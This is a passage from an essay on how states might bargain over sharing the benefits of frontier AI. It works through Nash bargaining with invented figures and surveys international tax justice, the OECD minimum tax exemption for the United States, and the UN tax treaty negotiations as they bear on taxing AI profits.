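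Justen doubts that such benefits would be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China would have to trust that the United States, then in sole control of the technology, would keep its side of the deal. He thinks the United States might have to share power as well, for instance by handing over the files that make up its best models or by giving China a veto over how it deploys them. He admits that the line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, because a very large, irreversible payment also changes the balance of power between two states.

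*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips from states that don't comply. The benefits would compensate members for what they lose by regulating. O'Keefe also thinks that using AI's gains to raise the whole world economy is a moral imperative, so he sees sharing the benefits as both compensation and a duty.

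Other proposals rely more on penalties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the most dangerous AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends "carrots and sticks" to bring in other countries. The carrots include time on the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer members. The sticks include banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, cutting off their supply of chips and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

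Suppose joining the treaty costs a small country $3 billion a year, leaving aside the treaty's effect on its safety. If the coalition pays it $4 billion a year to join, it signs and is $1 billion a year better off than before the coalition existed. If the coalition instead threatens it with $4 billion a year in trade losses for refusing, it also signs, but is $3 billion a year worse off. Its signature therefore doesn't show that the agreement made it better off.

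A single trade rule can both reward states that meet safety standards and penalize those that don't. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify states that meet safety standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both adopted the rule, most other states would have a strong reason to seek certification, even if neither power paid them anything.

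### How two states might divide a gain

Suppose that D, a country with leading AI developers, is negotiating with a partner, P. D offers AI services and money, and P offers data center sites, a market, and enforcement of D's safety rules. The figures here and below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. Without a deal, D would gain 600 from AI and P would gain 10. With a deal, they would gain 810 together.

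D and P would get 810 in total with the deal and 610 without it, so the deal creates a surplus of 200. P will refuse anything below 10 and D will refuse anything below 600, so the bargaining range for P's share is 10 to 210. Self-interest rules out every division outside this range but doesn't determine which division inside it they choose. P is better off signing for 11, and D is better off signing even if P gets 209.

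Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their no-deal outcomes. Here that means maximizing

(D's share − 600) × (P's share − 10),

where the shares add up to 810. If P gains 50, D gains 150 and the product is 7,500. If P gains 80, the product is 9,600. It peaks at 10,000, when each side gains 100, and then falls again. D therefore gets 700 and P gets 110.

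When each side values every additional dollar the same, the solution splits the surplus equally, because two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The surplus here is 810 − 10 − 600 = 200, so P receives its no-deal outcome of 10 plus half the surplus, or 110.

Nash did not simply assume that the parties would maximize a product. He set out conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only this rule meets all of them. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, a set of university lecture notes, lists four:

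- **Efficiency.** No other available deal would be better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get the same.
- **Scale.** The units in which each party measures its gains don't affect the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties lose options that they wouldn't have chosen anyway, the deal stays the same.

Nash used the symmetry condition to express equal bargaining skill, not a principle of justice. He also assumed that the parties were highly rational and knew each other's preferences. None of his conditions depends on need, population, or how D came to have 600. D and P gain the same amount, but D ends up with more than six times as much as P.

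Economists have also reached the equal split by modeling how negotiators behave. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that talks collapse. Two similar negotiators end up splitting the surplus equally.

### What moves the split

**Threats.** Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent, but states often can. Suppose P's hospitals and banks already rely on D's models, so that if talks fail and D cuts P off, P loses 40 instead of gaining 10. The surplus is now 250, because the two would have only 560 between them without a deal. Each gains 125, so P gets 85 and D gets 725. D is 25 better off without having offered anything new. P now gains from any deal that leaves it above −40, so it might accept one that left it with 5, which is less than the 10 it would have had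 without a deal before the threat.

Nash extended his theory to cases like this one in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). A threat changes the equal split only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it. If cutting P off also cost D 50 in lost sales, D's no-deal outcome would fall to 550 and P would get 110 again.

**Need.** Bargaining can give a country less because it needs the money more. The equal split assumes that an extra billion is worth as much to a poor country as to a rich one. Suppose instead that each extra billion matters less to P the more it already has. If the value of P's share grows with its square root, for example, going from 10 to 40 is worth as much to P as going from 40 to 90. Nash's rule then gives P 90 instead of 110, because P badly wants the first few billions and is less willing to risk them by holding out for more. In Rasmusen's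 model, too, the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

**Capacity.** Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition, which Demuynck calls controversial. Under their rule, each party's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. In the original example, either side could gain up to 200, so both rules give the same result. But suppose D shares only compute, and P lacks the electricity to gain more than 120 from it. Nash's rule still gives each side 100, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives D 125 and P 75 because P's power grid is poor. Mathematicians can't prove which condition a treaty should follow.

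**Competition.** If ten countries could host D's data centers and D needed only one, they would underbid one another until the winner got little more than 10. If P had something that two rival developers both needed, the developers would outbid each other until P got close to 210.

This is the reasoning behind *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought. It advises countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to exploit the United States' need for their help in beating China. For example, they could host secure data centers in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The advice is much less useful to a country with little electricity and no place in the chip supply chain.

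### Which demands of justice fit inside the range?

Principles of justice could recommend several different divisions of the 810. The table compares them with the bargained results.

| Case | D without a deal | P without a deal | D's share | P's share | Would a self-interested D sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus | 600 | 10 | 700 | 110 | Yes |
| D can cut P off | 600 | −40 | 725 | 85 | Yes |
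| P's people get enough for their basic needs | 600 | 10 | 660 | 150 | Yes, though it would rather pay less |
| Equal division of the total | 600 | 10 | 405 | 405 | No |
| Fairer starting positions | 400 | 100 | 555 | 255 | Only if the positions really change |

If P needed 150 to provide everyone with clean water, clinics and schools, that amount would fall inside the range and leave D 60 better off than with no deal. The parties could therefore choose a point in the range on grounds of justice without asking D to accept a loss. But bargaining alone would give P only 110, so D's negotiators would have to accept P's need as a reason to pay more, or voters would have to make them pay more. If P needed 230, no treaty that D signed out of self-interest could cover it all. The humanitarian duty to meet the full need would remain, so D or other rich states would have to pay at least the last 20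 as aid.

Equal division falls outside the range. D would get 405, which is 195 less than it has without a deal, so it would refuse. D's refusal does not show that equal division is unjust. No legislature can tax D without its consent, as a national legislature could tax D's firms.

Justice could also apply to the starting positions, since background justice is as relevant here as it was to the landless man's wage. Suppose D earns 200 of its 600 only because of unfair rules on trade and patents. Under fair rules, D would have 400, P would have 100 and other countries would have the rest. The surplus would then be 310, so each side would gain 155 and P would get 255. This is more than double P's earlier share, under the same method of bargaining.

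However, D actually has 600, so it would refuse a treaty that left it with 555. Putting fairer numbers into the formula doesn't change the starting positions. Someone has to change the rules before the bargaining begins, and between states D would usually have to agree to those changes too. Bargaining from unfair positions gives D little reason to agree.

Some corrections don't need D's consent. If a UN fund or a rival power gave P a free model that it could run on its own machines, P's no-deal outcome might rise from 10 to 40. Bargaining would then give P 125 instead of 110. Even if P never used the free model, having it would improve P's terms with D. The UN's planned fund could have this effect, although it would have no power to make D pay more.

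### Can a deal be unfair if both sides gain?

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of their weak position, which can happen even when they gain. Suppose D offers P 12 and refuses to negotiate. P accepts because 12 is more than the 10 P would have without a deal. P gains 2 and D gains 198.

Whether this is exploitation depends on what P should have received. The standard could be half the surplus, the price that competing developers would have paid, enough to meet basic needs, or the result of bargaining from fair positions. An offer of 12 fails all four standards and an offer of 110 meets only the first, so people who agree that 12 is exploitative may still disagree about 110.

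D could say that it was free to ignore P, which would have left P with 10, so leaving P with 12 can't be worse. This argument is hard to answer, because a rule against unfair deals could leave P with no deal at all. One reply is that D owes P more once they produce something together. P contributes to the whole 200, so it can object to getting one percent of it, while a country that D never dealt with could not. Sangiovanni's view that people who cooperate owe one another a fair return supports this reply. Someone who thinks that D also had a duty to help P would deny that D was free to ignore P in the first place.

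#### Pressure

Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could use benefit sharing to coerce others. It could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for an agreement that mostly protects its own lead. In the example, D's restrictions would lower P from 10 to −40, and lifting them would be worth 50 to P. But this would only return P to 10, so D could not fairly count the 50 as a benefit it had shared.

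Some restrictions are acceptable under this reasoning. If D limits access to a model because terrorists could use it to make a biological weapon, D has a good reason, and P may have had no claim to unrestricted access. But if D offers to lift the limit in return for P's vote on an unrelated technical standard, either the danger was not D's real reason or D is willing to trade safety for influence.

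International law voids a treaty that a state obtained through an unlawful threat of force, but generally not one obtained through hard economic bargaining. P could therefore have a good moral complaint about a treaty that still binds it.

#### Bad information

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences, but a developer state probably knows much more than its partners about what an AI system will earn. Suppose D knows that the deal is worth 810 in total, while P believes it is worth 650. P thinks the surplus is 40, asks for half of it, and ends up with 30 in total. D keeps 780, and P may be satisfied with the deal until it learns the true figure.

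P could protect itself by asking for half of whatever the surplus turns out to be, so it would not need to know the total in advance. This would require access to D's accounts, and D would have a reason to understate its profits. Independent estimates, perhaps from the UN's scientific panel, would help.

#### People outside the room

A deal can benefit both governments but harm people whom neither represents properly. P's government might gain 100 from hosting data centers while nearby villagers lose 5 because the centers use their water. The government could easily compensate them, but bargaining with D gives it no reason to.

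People in other countries can lose too. If P promises to enforce D's export controls against a neighbor, Q, and Q loses 30, the net gain to the three countries is 170. P and D would still split 200, because neither has to count Q's loss. If the controls are justified, Q may have no claim to compensation, but somebody should still have to give Q a reason.

#### Payment for being dangerous

Justen warns that rewards for slowing down could encourage states to speed up first, to have more to bargain with. Suppose P spends 15 a year on a risky AI program that raises its no-deal outcome from 10 to 60. Its bargained share rises from 110 to 135, which leaves it with 120 after paying for the program, a gain of 10. D loses 25, and the world has one more dangerous AI program.

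If states have a duty not to endanger other countries, P has no more claim to be paid for stopping than a thief has to be paid for returning a stolen bicycle. D might still find it sensible to pay, but justice would not require it. A country that never started a dangerous program would have a better claim to help than P, but less bargaining power to get it.

### Why settle for bargained terms?

One reason is that the parties consent, and governments usually know more about what their countries need than outsiders do. A philosopher might calculate that P is owed 150 worth of clinics when its people would rather have electricity. O'Keefe wants the states likely to receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" in deciding which commitments they would find attractive. But their consent carries less weight if they gave it to avoid a cutoff, or if their governments did not consult the people affected.

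Another reason is stability. If each party does better inside an agreement than outside it, neither wants to leave. In the basic example, D would lose 100 a year by leaving. A treaty that gave P 405 would last only if successive governments of D were willing to lose 195 a year.

This advantage lasts only as long as the no-deal outcomes stay roughly the same. Suppose the two states agree on 700 and 110, and five years later D could earn 750 without P while the total with P is still 810. D would do better by leaving, and if they renegotiate, P's share falls to 35. Such a shift could happen quickly in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on this gap. A state that pulls ahead after signing may have little reason to keep the agreement.

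Justen's remedies include phased steps that each side can reverse and having a neutral party hold valuable assets that a state loses if it breaks the deal. He calls the second idea speculative. In the example, D would stay if leaving meant forfeiting assets worth more than 50 a year. But he warns that a state with very advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with little loss to itself. If other states expected this, they might refuse deals that would otherwise benefit everyone.

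The developer state has a similar worry about its partners. O'Keefe warns that a member could take shared chips and models, leave the coalition, and use them to undermine it. D can avoid this by sharing only what it can withdraw, but that power to withdraw also lowers P's no-deal outcome to −40. As a compromise, P could keep permanent copies of modest models only.

#### Will states comply?

Dennis and colleagues point out that promises between states often lack strong enforcement, whereas a domestic court can make a debtor pay. Terms that reward both sides for complying need less enforcement. If D pays P each year for inspecting data centers, P has a reason to keep inspecting and D has a reason to keep paying.

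This works less well for promises of restraint, because a state can break them secretly. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a safety pact does not need trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, doubts that such confidence is possible with China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News (Associated Press, September 2026).

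According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is most stable when breaking it first adds the least to a state's chance of winning the race. It is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a state that breaks it then gives up more safety.

Suppose winning the race is worth 400 to a state, and cheating raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of 40. If cheating also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which the state would lose 2,000, the expected loss is 60, so the state complies. If it could hide its work long enough to raise its chance of winning by 25 points, the expected gain would be 100 and the state would cheat. Inspections help by catching the work before it gives the state much of a lead.

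These calculations depend on what governments believe. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese AI companies and policymakers think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down. If a slowdown would cost China 50 and its government valued the added safety at 20, China would want at least 30 in return. If the slowdown were worth 80 to the United States after its own costs, any payment between 30 and 80 would benefit both countries. If American officials valued the slowdown at 25, there would be no deal, even if AI were as dangerous as the most worried researchers fear.

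Rivals can cooperate without such payments if they both fear the same thing enough. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares its proposed agreement to defensive alliances between adversaries against a common enemy, citing Churchill's willingness to side with anyone against Hitler. But the agreement might have to last for decades, and the comparison is weaker if one side doubts that the threat is real.

The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) opposes package deals altogether. It argues that the United States and China should keep safety talks separate from their economic rivalry and aim for enough openness that neither side can use suspicion as an excuse to race. A commentator's account linked to Chinese state television had already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's technology. Separate talks might ease that fear, but they could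 also weaken poorer countries' bargaining position. If the two powers can agree on safety without them, poorer countries have less to offer in exchange for a share of the benefits.

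## What does the division of tax between states show?

In the bargaining examples, a developer state counts its companies' AI profits, and the tax on them, as its own from the start. Whether it may do so depends partly on how states divide the right to tax. At home, a legislature can set taxes by its own view of justice. When a company earns money in several countries, no legislature covers them all, so governments negotiate over who may tax what. They have signed about 3,000 bilateral tax treaties (Kern 2020, *Illusions of Justice in International Taxation*). Tax is therefore the closest existing test of whether a rule based on justice within a state can also be based on justice between states.

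### Who may tax a multinational's profit?

Imagine an AI company with headquarters in country R, data centers in country S and subscribers in country M. It makes a profit of $100 million a year. R taxes company profits at 20 percent, S at 25 percent and M at 30 percent. The table shows how much tax, in millions of dollars, each country would collect under four possible rules.

| Rule | R | S | M |
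|---|---|---|---|
| Residence: tax where the company is based | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Source: tax where production happens | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Market: tax where the customers are | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Formula: split the profit by staff, assets and sales | 6 | 7.5 | 12 |

Under the formula, each country taxes a share of the profit equal to its average share of the company's staff, assets and sales. If R has 60 percent of the staff, 20 percent of the assets and 10 percent of the sales, its average is 30 percent, so it taxes $30 million of profit. S also taxes $30 million, and M taxes $40 million.

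If all three countries taxed the whole profit, the company would owe $75 million. It might instead owe almost nothing if it transferred ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven and had its other offices pay that subsidiary to use the model, so that the profit appeared in the haven. Kern reports that in 2014 Apple paid $50 in tax on every $1 million of profit from its European operations.

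The League of Nations drew up the first model tax treaties in 1928, mainly to prevent double taxation (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Those treaties divided taxing rights by residence and source, and assumed that a business has a physical presence where it earns money. A company can now earn large profits in M without an office or employees there, and M may have no right to tax them.

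Lyla Latif, a Kenyan lawyer, argues that tax rules favor the country of residence because of colonial history. Most of today's developing countries were colonies in the 1920s, she says, so the United States and European countries wrote the rules almost alone (interview in the German newspaper taz, *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*). Bargaining power later had a similar effect. The legal scholar Charles Irish observed in 1974 that countries often gave up tax to attract foreign capital and technology, as Western Europe did in its treaties with the United States after the Second World War.

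Reuven Avi-Yonah, another tax scholar, sees some concern for poorer countries in the same rules, because the source country usually taxes first and the residence country has to relieve any double taxation. Both accounts can be right, since a country that hosts a factory may tax the factory's profit first, but the OECD's model treaty does not let the source country tax royalties. AI companies sell services and license software, so the less generous rules may matter more to their customers' governments.

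### Inter-nation equity

The economists Richard and Peggy Musgrave called the fair division of tax between countries inter-nation equity. In an example from their 1972 essay, country A has plenty of capital and few materials, while country B has the reverse. A's investors earn more in B than they could at home, say $120 million instead of $50 million. The extra $70 million depends on B's materials, and the Musgraves thought B should take a share of it through tax, in addition to the wages its workers earn. A country whose cheap hydropower attracts data centers could make the same argument.

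Later writers stretched the idea so far that it can justify "virtually any possible stance", as the tax scholar Ivan Ozai puts it. In *Allocative Justice as a Constraint on Fiscal Imperialism in International Tax*, a 2025 article in the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, Okanga and Brooks therefore separate two claims that people often confuse. Allocative justice divides the right to tax by economic connection, so a state with more of the factors that produced the income gets more of the tax. Redistributive justice, which they associate with cosmopolitan theories, transfers tax revenue from rich countries to poor ones, usually to pay for development or humanitarian needs.

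A country can have an allocative claim regardless of its wealth. Norway would have one if it hosted data centers. A very poor country with no chip minerals or data centers and few subscribers would have almost none, so it could appeal only to redistribution.

Okanga and Brooks advise low-income countries to insist on allocative justice and to refuse tax deals that give away revenue they have a good claim to. If these countries accept aid in place of that revenue, they receive what they were owed as a gift, and the donor decides the amount and the conditions. Waris (2026), in *Africa is writing the global tax rules*, wants African governments to keep the tax on money earned in their own countries so that they depend less on aid and loans. These governments collect about $16 in tax for every $100 their economies produce, compared with about $34 in most wealthy countries.

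### Does hosting economic activity create a right to tax?

Kern thinks the usual arguments for allocating tax by economic connection fail. He criticises what he calls the Capture Principle, which holds that each state should have rights to tax income from economic activity within its borders, and that the value of those rights should be proportionate to the amount of income. He finds the idea in a 1918 article by T.S. Adams, one of the architects of the international tax system, and in the OECD's slogan that companies should pay tax "where value is created". Kern examines three defences of the principle.

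According to the **fair play** argument, a company that uses a country's roads and courts should pay tax there, because people shouldn't free-ride on schemes that benefit them. Kern replies that this principle requires people to do their part but doesn't determine what their part is. He imagines a city choosing between a subway that charges everyone $2 and one that charges most riders $2.50 and gives free passes to the poorest residents. Passengers with free passes are not free-riding, because they are following the rules of the scheme. Choosing between the schemes is a separate question about how to share the subway's costs and benefits. Similarly, a company may act wrongly by dodging an existing tax, but the duty not to free-ride can't determine which state should have the right to impose that tax.

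**Compensation.** A host country could justify taxing foreign companies' profits as recovering what the companies cost it, but those profits often don't match the costs. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion from a country and costs its public services $2 million, while a mining firm earns $5 million and does $20 million of damage to the roads. Compensation would require $2 million from the AI company and $20 million from the mining firm, but a 20 percent profit tax would raise $200 million from the first and $1 million from the second. Kern thinks user fees would fit this principle much better than a profit tax.

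**Contribution.** The argument Kern considers strongest, which includes the Musgraves' example, is that states help to create opportunities for profit and so deserve part of the proceeds. He replies, as before, that many other ways of assigning taxing rights could reward contribution at least as well as the Capture Principle does.

Kern denies that fair play, compensation or contribution gives host states proportionate taxing rights, though he does not reject the three as moral principles. He also says that his arguments cast doubt on what he calls the Affiliation Principle, which holds that each state should be able to tax the worldwide income of all its members and of nobody else. A developer state would rely on this principle if it claimed AI profits simply because the companies were its own.

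Kern would instead judge taxing rights by how they distribute advantages among people. A state might then have a right to tax income it did nothing to create, and a host state without a proportionate right would not necessarily suffer an injustice.

Kern acknowledges that this has an awkward consequence. If Namibia could tax a Parisian's restaurant in New York, the world's income might be more fairly distributed, but the Parisian could complain of taxation without representation. Kern treats this as a question of legitimacy and sets it aside to concentrate on justice. Governments negotiating a treaty could not do the same, because they would have to explain to their taxpayers why a foreign state was taxing them.

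His argument also has a drawback for the countries Okanga and Brooks want to protect. If economic connection gives no special claim, a poor country can't say that the tax on its mines is its own. It can say that its people need the money more, but rich states may deny that this obliges them to do anything. Until states accept Kern's broader standard, poor countries would probably be unwise to give up the narrower claim.

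### The globalized myth of ownership

Murphy and Nagel argue that pretax income has no moral standing of its own, but, as Kern notes, they deliberately left international tax out of their book. Risse and Meyer (2018) extend the argument to countries in *The Globalized Myth of Ownership and Its Implications for Tax Competition*. They call it a myth that a country's gross national income, the total its residents earn at home and abroad, shows how much income the country may justifiably dispose of. They reject this view even if the figure is corrected for certain kinds of tax competition.

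National income can't be a neutral starting point, because it already reflects international rules. If an American AI company earns $10 billion in profit from customers in India, that profit counts toward American income. The amount depends on whether India protects the company's software from copying, as international trade rules require, and on how much of the profit India may tax.

The parallel with domestic law is incomplete because many governments write the rules that shape national income. Nagel would conclude that nobody owes other countries a justification for the resulting shares. Risse and Meyer can reject that conclusion because Risse counts the global trading system among his grounds of justice.

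Their conclusion that national income doesn't settle what a country may keep also doesn't imply that the country must give most of it away. Risse reserves economic equality for people who share a state, so a rich country could find, after considering every ground of justice, that it may keep most of its income, though its national accounts alone wouldn't justify that answer.

### What tax competition does to a state's choices

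A state's right to tax raises little revenue if capital moves abroad when the state taxes it. Dietsch and Rixen, in *Justice and International Tax Competition* (2010), define fiscal self-determination as a state's ability to choose the size of its budget and how much to redistribute. They argue that competition for mobile capital weakens a state's control over both.

Dietsch and Rixen report that the average tax rate on company profits in OECD countries fell from about 50 percent in 1975 to under 30 percent in 2005, but revenue from the tax stayed at about 2.5 percent of output because governments taxed a wider range of profits. The tax burden moved toward labor and smaller domestic firms. Developing countries lacked the administrative capacity to widen their tax base, so they lost revenue. One estimate that Dietsch and Rixen cite put the loss from shifting paper profits at $160 billion a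 year.

They propose two principles. The *membership principle* makes people and companies liable to tax in the countries whose public services and infrastructure they use. They compare a company that produces in one country and books its profit in a tax haven to a member of a cheap gym who finds that his card also opens the door of an expensive one and keeps quiet about it.

Under the *intentionality principle*, a tax cut is legitimate only if the government would have made it even without the inflow of foreign capital. A cut made because voters wanted a smaller state would be legitimate, but a 5 percent rate for foreign data centers would not be if the government would never have offered it otherwise. The test is hard to apply because any finance minister can claim a domestic reason, and it would be toughest on poor countries that have little besides low taxes to attract investors.

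Kern cites Dietsch and Rixen among the writers who rely on fair play, and his subway example weakens the gym analogy. The analogy assumes that each gym already has the right to set its own fees, but states are negotiating over the equivalent right to tax. Dietsch and Rixen also have another reason for the membership principle. They think self-government serves individuals best, and that a state can't govern itself if its tax base moves abroad. Kern could consider that reason, since it is based on what taxing rights do for people.

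Dietsch and Rixen describe their principles as conditions that make justice possible, not as principles of justice. They also want an International Tax Organization, modeled on the World Trade Organization, to enforce these principles, but governments have not set up any body that strong.

### The OECD minimum tax and the American exemption

In 2021, more than 130 countries in a body run by the OECD agreed on a two-part plan. One part, which would give market countries the right to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals, has stalled. The deadlines for signing the necessary treaty have passed, according to A&M Tax, a tax advisory firm, and some governments doubt that the gain is worth the complexity. In October 2026, the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy (Pinner 2026, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

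The other part, a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals, is in force in many countries. Suppose a subsidiary in a tax haven earns $100 million and pays 5 percent tax. Leaving aside some allowances, it has paid $10 million less than the minimum. The haven can collect that sum through its own top-up tax. If it doesn't, the money can go to the country where the group is based or, if that country doesn't collect it either, to other countries where the group operates.

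The United States objected to the last of these powers, which could let foreign governments collect tax on profits that an American company made in the United States. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that Donald Trump withdrew the country from the plan in January 2025, and that in May Congress proposed extra taxes on investors from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". In June the G7, a club of large, rich democracies, agreed to exempt American corporate groups, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the exemption on January 5, 2026.

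The United States bargained with a threat, which worked much as threats do in Nash's theory. Other governments gave up a right to tax, and in return the United States withdrew a tax it had not yet imposed. Some of those governments worried that the exemption would put their own companies at a disadvantage.

Officials defended the deal mostly on grounds of sovereignty and order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it protected American businesses from "extraterritorial overreach" (The Independent's *US-based multinational companies will be exempt from global tax deal*). The formal justification was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*). The Irish government spoke of co-existence with the American system (Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026)). OECD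 Secretary-General Mathias Cormann came closest to an argument from justice when he said the package protected the ability of all countries, "particularly developing ones", to be the first to tax income generated in their territory (IBFD's *OECD Announces Safe Harbours and Incentive Alignment in Pillar Two Package*).

Cormann is partly right, because a country's own top-up tax still applies to American subsidiaries there. But the exemption gives a haven less incentive to impose that tax on them, since other countries can no longer collect what the haven doesn't. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the participating governments had moved on to new guidance and to rules for reviewing one another's laws.

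### What governments say at the UN tax talks

The 54 states of the African Group sought a tax treaty at the UN because they were dissatisfied with the OECD. In 2023 the General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to move ahead, over the objections of most wealthy countries. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025, objecting that decisions no longer required consensus. The other governments' sixth session began in Nairobi on November 30, 2026, and is due to end on December 10. According to Bajpai, three more sessions will follow before the treaty goes to the General Assembly in September 2027.

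Article 5, on the fair allocation of taxing rights, is the core of the text. The January version, in the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), declared that countries where value, markets, revenues or economic activities are located "have a right to tax a portion of the income", and required parties to renegotiate conflicting treaties. The July draft dropped the duty to renegotiate and said instead that a fair allocation would "reflect the real economic contribution" of each country, including countries where users or data are located.

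Governments argued about this version in New York in August. The table summarizes some of their positions, as recorded in the *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) by Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that favors the treaty.

| State | What it wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A broad list of links, including users and data | Counting only economic activity and value creation had caused the present unfairness |
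| India | Any one link to be enough | The draft could mean that a country needed all of them |
| United Kingdom | New market rights only over the largest, most profitable groups | A general right for market countries went too far |
| South Korea | More weight for residence | The draft overemphasized source |
| Switzerland | An explicit aim of avoiding double taxation | Without double taxation, nobody would need to allocate rights |
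| Germany | Clearer terms | Many of the concepts had no settled legal meaning |

France remarked that each country seemed to have its own concept of fairness, and these concepts tend to suit the countries that hold them. For example, Kenya and India have many users of foreign services, while South Korea is home to large multinationals. This doesn't make the arguments insincere, and the British position concedes something Britain could have refused.

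Nearly all these governments argue over which economic connections should count, a dispute within allocative justice. Few base their claim to a share on being poor. Brazil went somewhat further during the debate on sustainable development, proposing that tax cooperation should help correct historical and structural inequalities. If Kern is right, the dispute over connections is mistaken, and delegates should ask what each rule would do for people.

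Human Rights Watch's *UN: Global Tax System Undermines Rights, Development* (2026) sets out a different argument, made by seven human rights groups, that governments must use "the maximum of [their] available resources" to provide education, health care and social security, and must cooperate internationally to do so. The quoted phrase comes from the Covenant that also recognizes the right to share in science. On this argument, a tax rule that drains a poor state's budget is wrong because of what its people lose, even if the state has little economic connection to the profit.

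In Nairobi, Kenya presented a new text of Article 5 on behalf of the African Group that starts from a right to tax and then provides for cooperation where claims overlap. Pakistan complained that the latest draft, which negotiators had received in November, granted no right to tax. Tax Justice Network's live-updates page, *UN tax convention*, records both interventions. So far, governments have come closer to agreeing that taxing rights should be fair than to agreeing that any state has such rights.

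### Taxing AI profits across borders

A draft protocol in the UN package would let countries tax payments to foreign companies for services, including automated digital services, though negotiators have not settled the rates (EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026)). A subscription to an AI model would probably count as an automated digital service. If customers in Kenya paid a foreign AI company $200 million a year and Kenya taxed the payments at 5 percent, Kenya would collect $10 million a year, even if the company had no office there.

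A tax on payments is easy to collect but crude. If the company's profit on those sales were $20 million, the tax would take half of it, and a company losing money would still have to pay. The company might raise its prices, and Kenyan customers would then bear part of the cost. Taxing a share of the profit would avoid this, but Kenya would need access to the company's accounts.

Dividing AI revenue by sales would also leave out many of the people with the greatest needs. Suppose a treaty distributed $10 billion a year. A country with 1 percent of the world's people and 0.1 percent of AI spending would get $10 million if shares followed sales and $100 million if they followed population. An agreement could combine the two methods. It could let each country tax the AI business connected with it, then share part of what remained by population or need. The first step would rest on allocative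 justice and the second on redistribution, so a government that rejected one could still accept the other.

#### Is the tax on AI profits the developer state's own?

Suppose companies in a developer state, D, earn $100 billion a year from AI, including $60 billion from customers abroad. D taxes all these earnings at 20 percent and collects $20 billion, $12 billion of it from foreign sales.

On Nagel's view, D may treat the whole $20 billion as its own, subject to its treaties and humanitarian duties. Under Okanga and Brooks's allocative standard, D's claim to part of the $12 billion would be doubtful, because other countries supplied the customers and perhaps the minerals or the data centers. Kern's argument also puts the remaining $8 billion in question, since neither the companies' nationality nor the location of their work would settle who should tax it. For Risse and Meyer, D could not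 infer from its national income how much of the money it may justifiably keep.

D could reply that its taxpayers funded the universities, research and courts that made the companies possible. That is a serious reason for letting D keep a good share. But it is an argument from contribution, so D has to accept the same argument from countries that contributed in other ways.

D's officials may still plan a budget around tax they lawfully collect. People rely on existing rules, and Kern accepts that such rules can create legitimate expectations. But D can't treat having collected the money as proof that anything it shares is a gift. If some of the tax should have gone to other countries, D would only be passing on their revenue.

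#### Designing a revenue-sharing clause

The base for calculating contributions matters because of tax competition. If each member had to share 10 percent of its AI tax revenue, D would owe $2 billion at a tax rate of 20 percent and $1 billion at a rate of 10 percent. Cutting its tax rate could therefore halve D's contribution and also attract more AI companies. If members instead had to share 2 percent of AI profits, D would owe $2 billion at either rate.

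The treaty would also need a rule for deciding where AI profits arise. A company can move the ownership of a model to another country much more easily than it can move a factory. A rule that divides profits according to staff, data centers and sales would be harder to manipulate than one that assigns them to the country where the subsidiary that owns the model is based. The Windfall Clause avoids the problem by collecting directly from companies, but only from those that sign it.

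The minimum tax also shows how such a clause could break down. The United States, which had the most to lose, obtained an exemption by threatening the other states, and it also holds most of the world's AI compute. Other countries kept the power to tax profits in their own territory. A clause confirming each country's right to tax AI services sold to its residents would build on that power and would not depend on yearly payments from the developer state. It would still depend on that state's restraint, because the United States has already opposed digital services taxes that several governments introduced on their own.

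## Were earlier benefit-sharing treaties owed or bargained?

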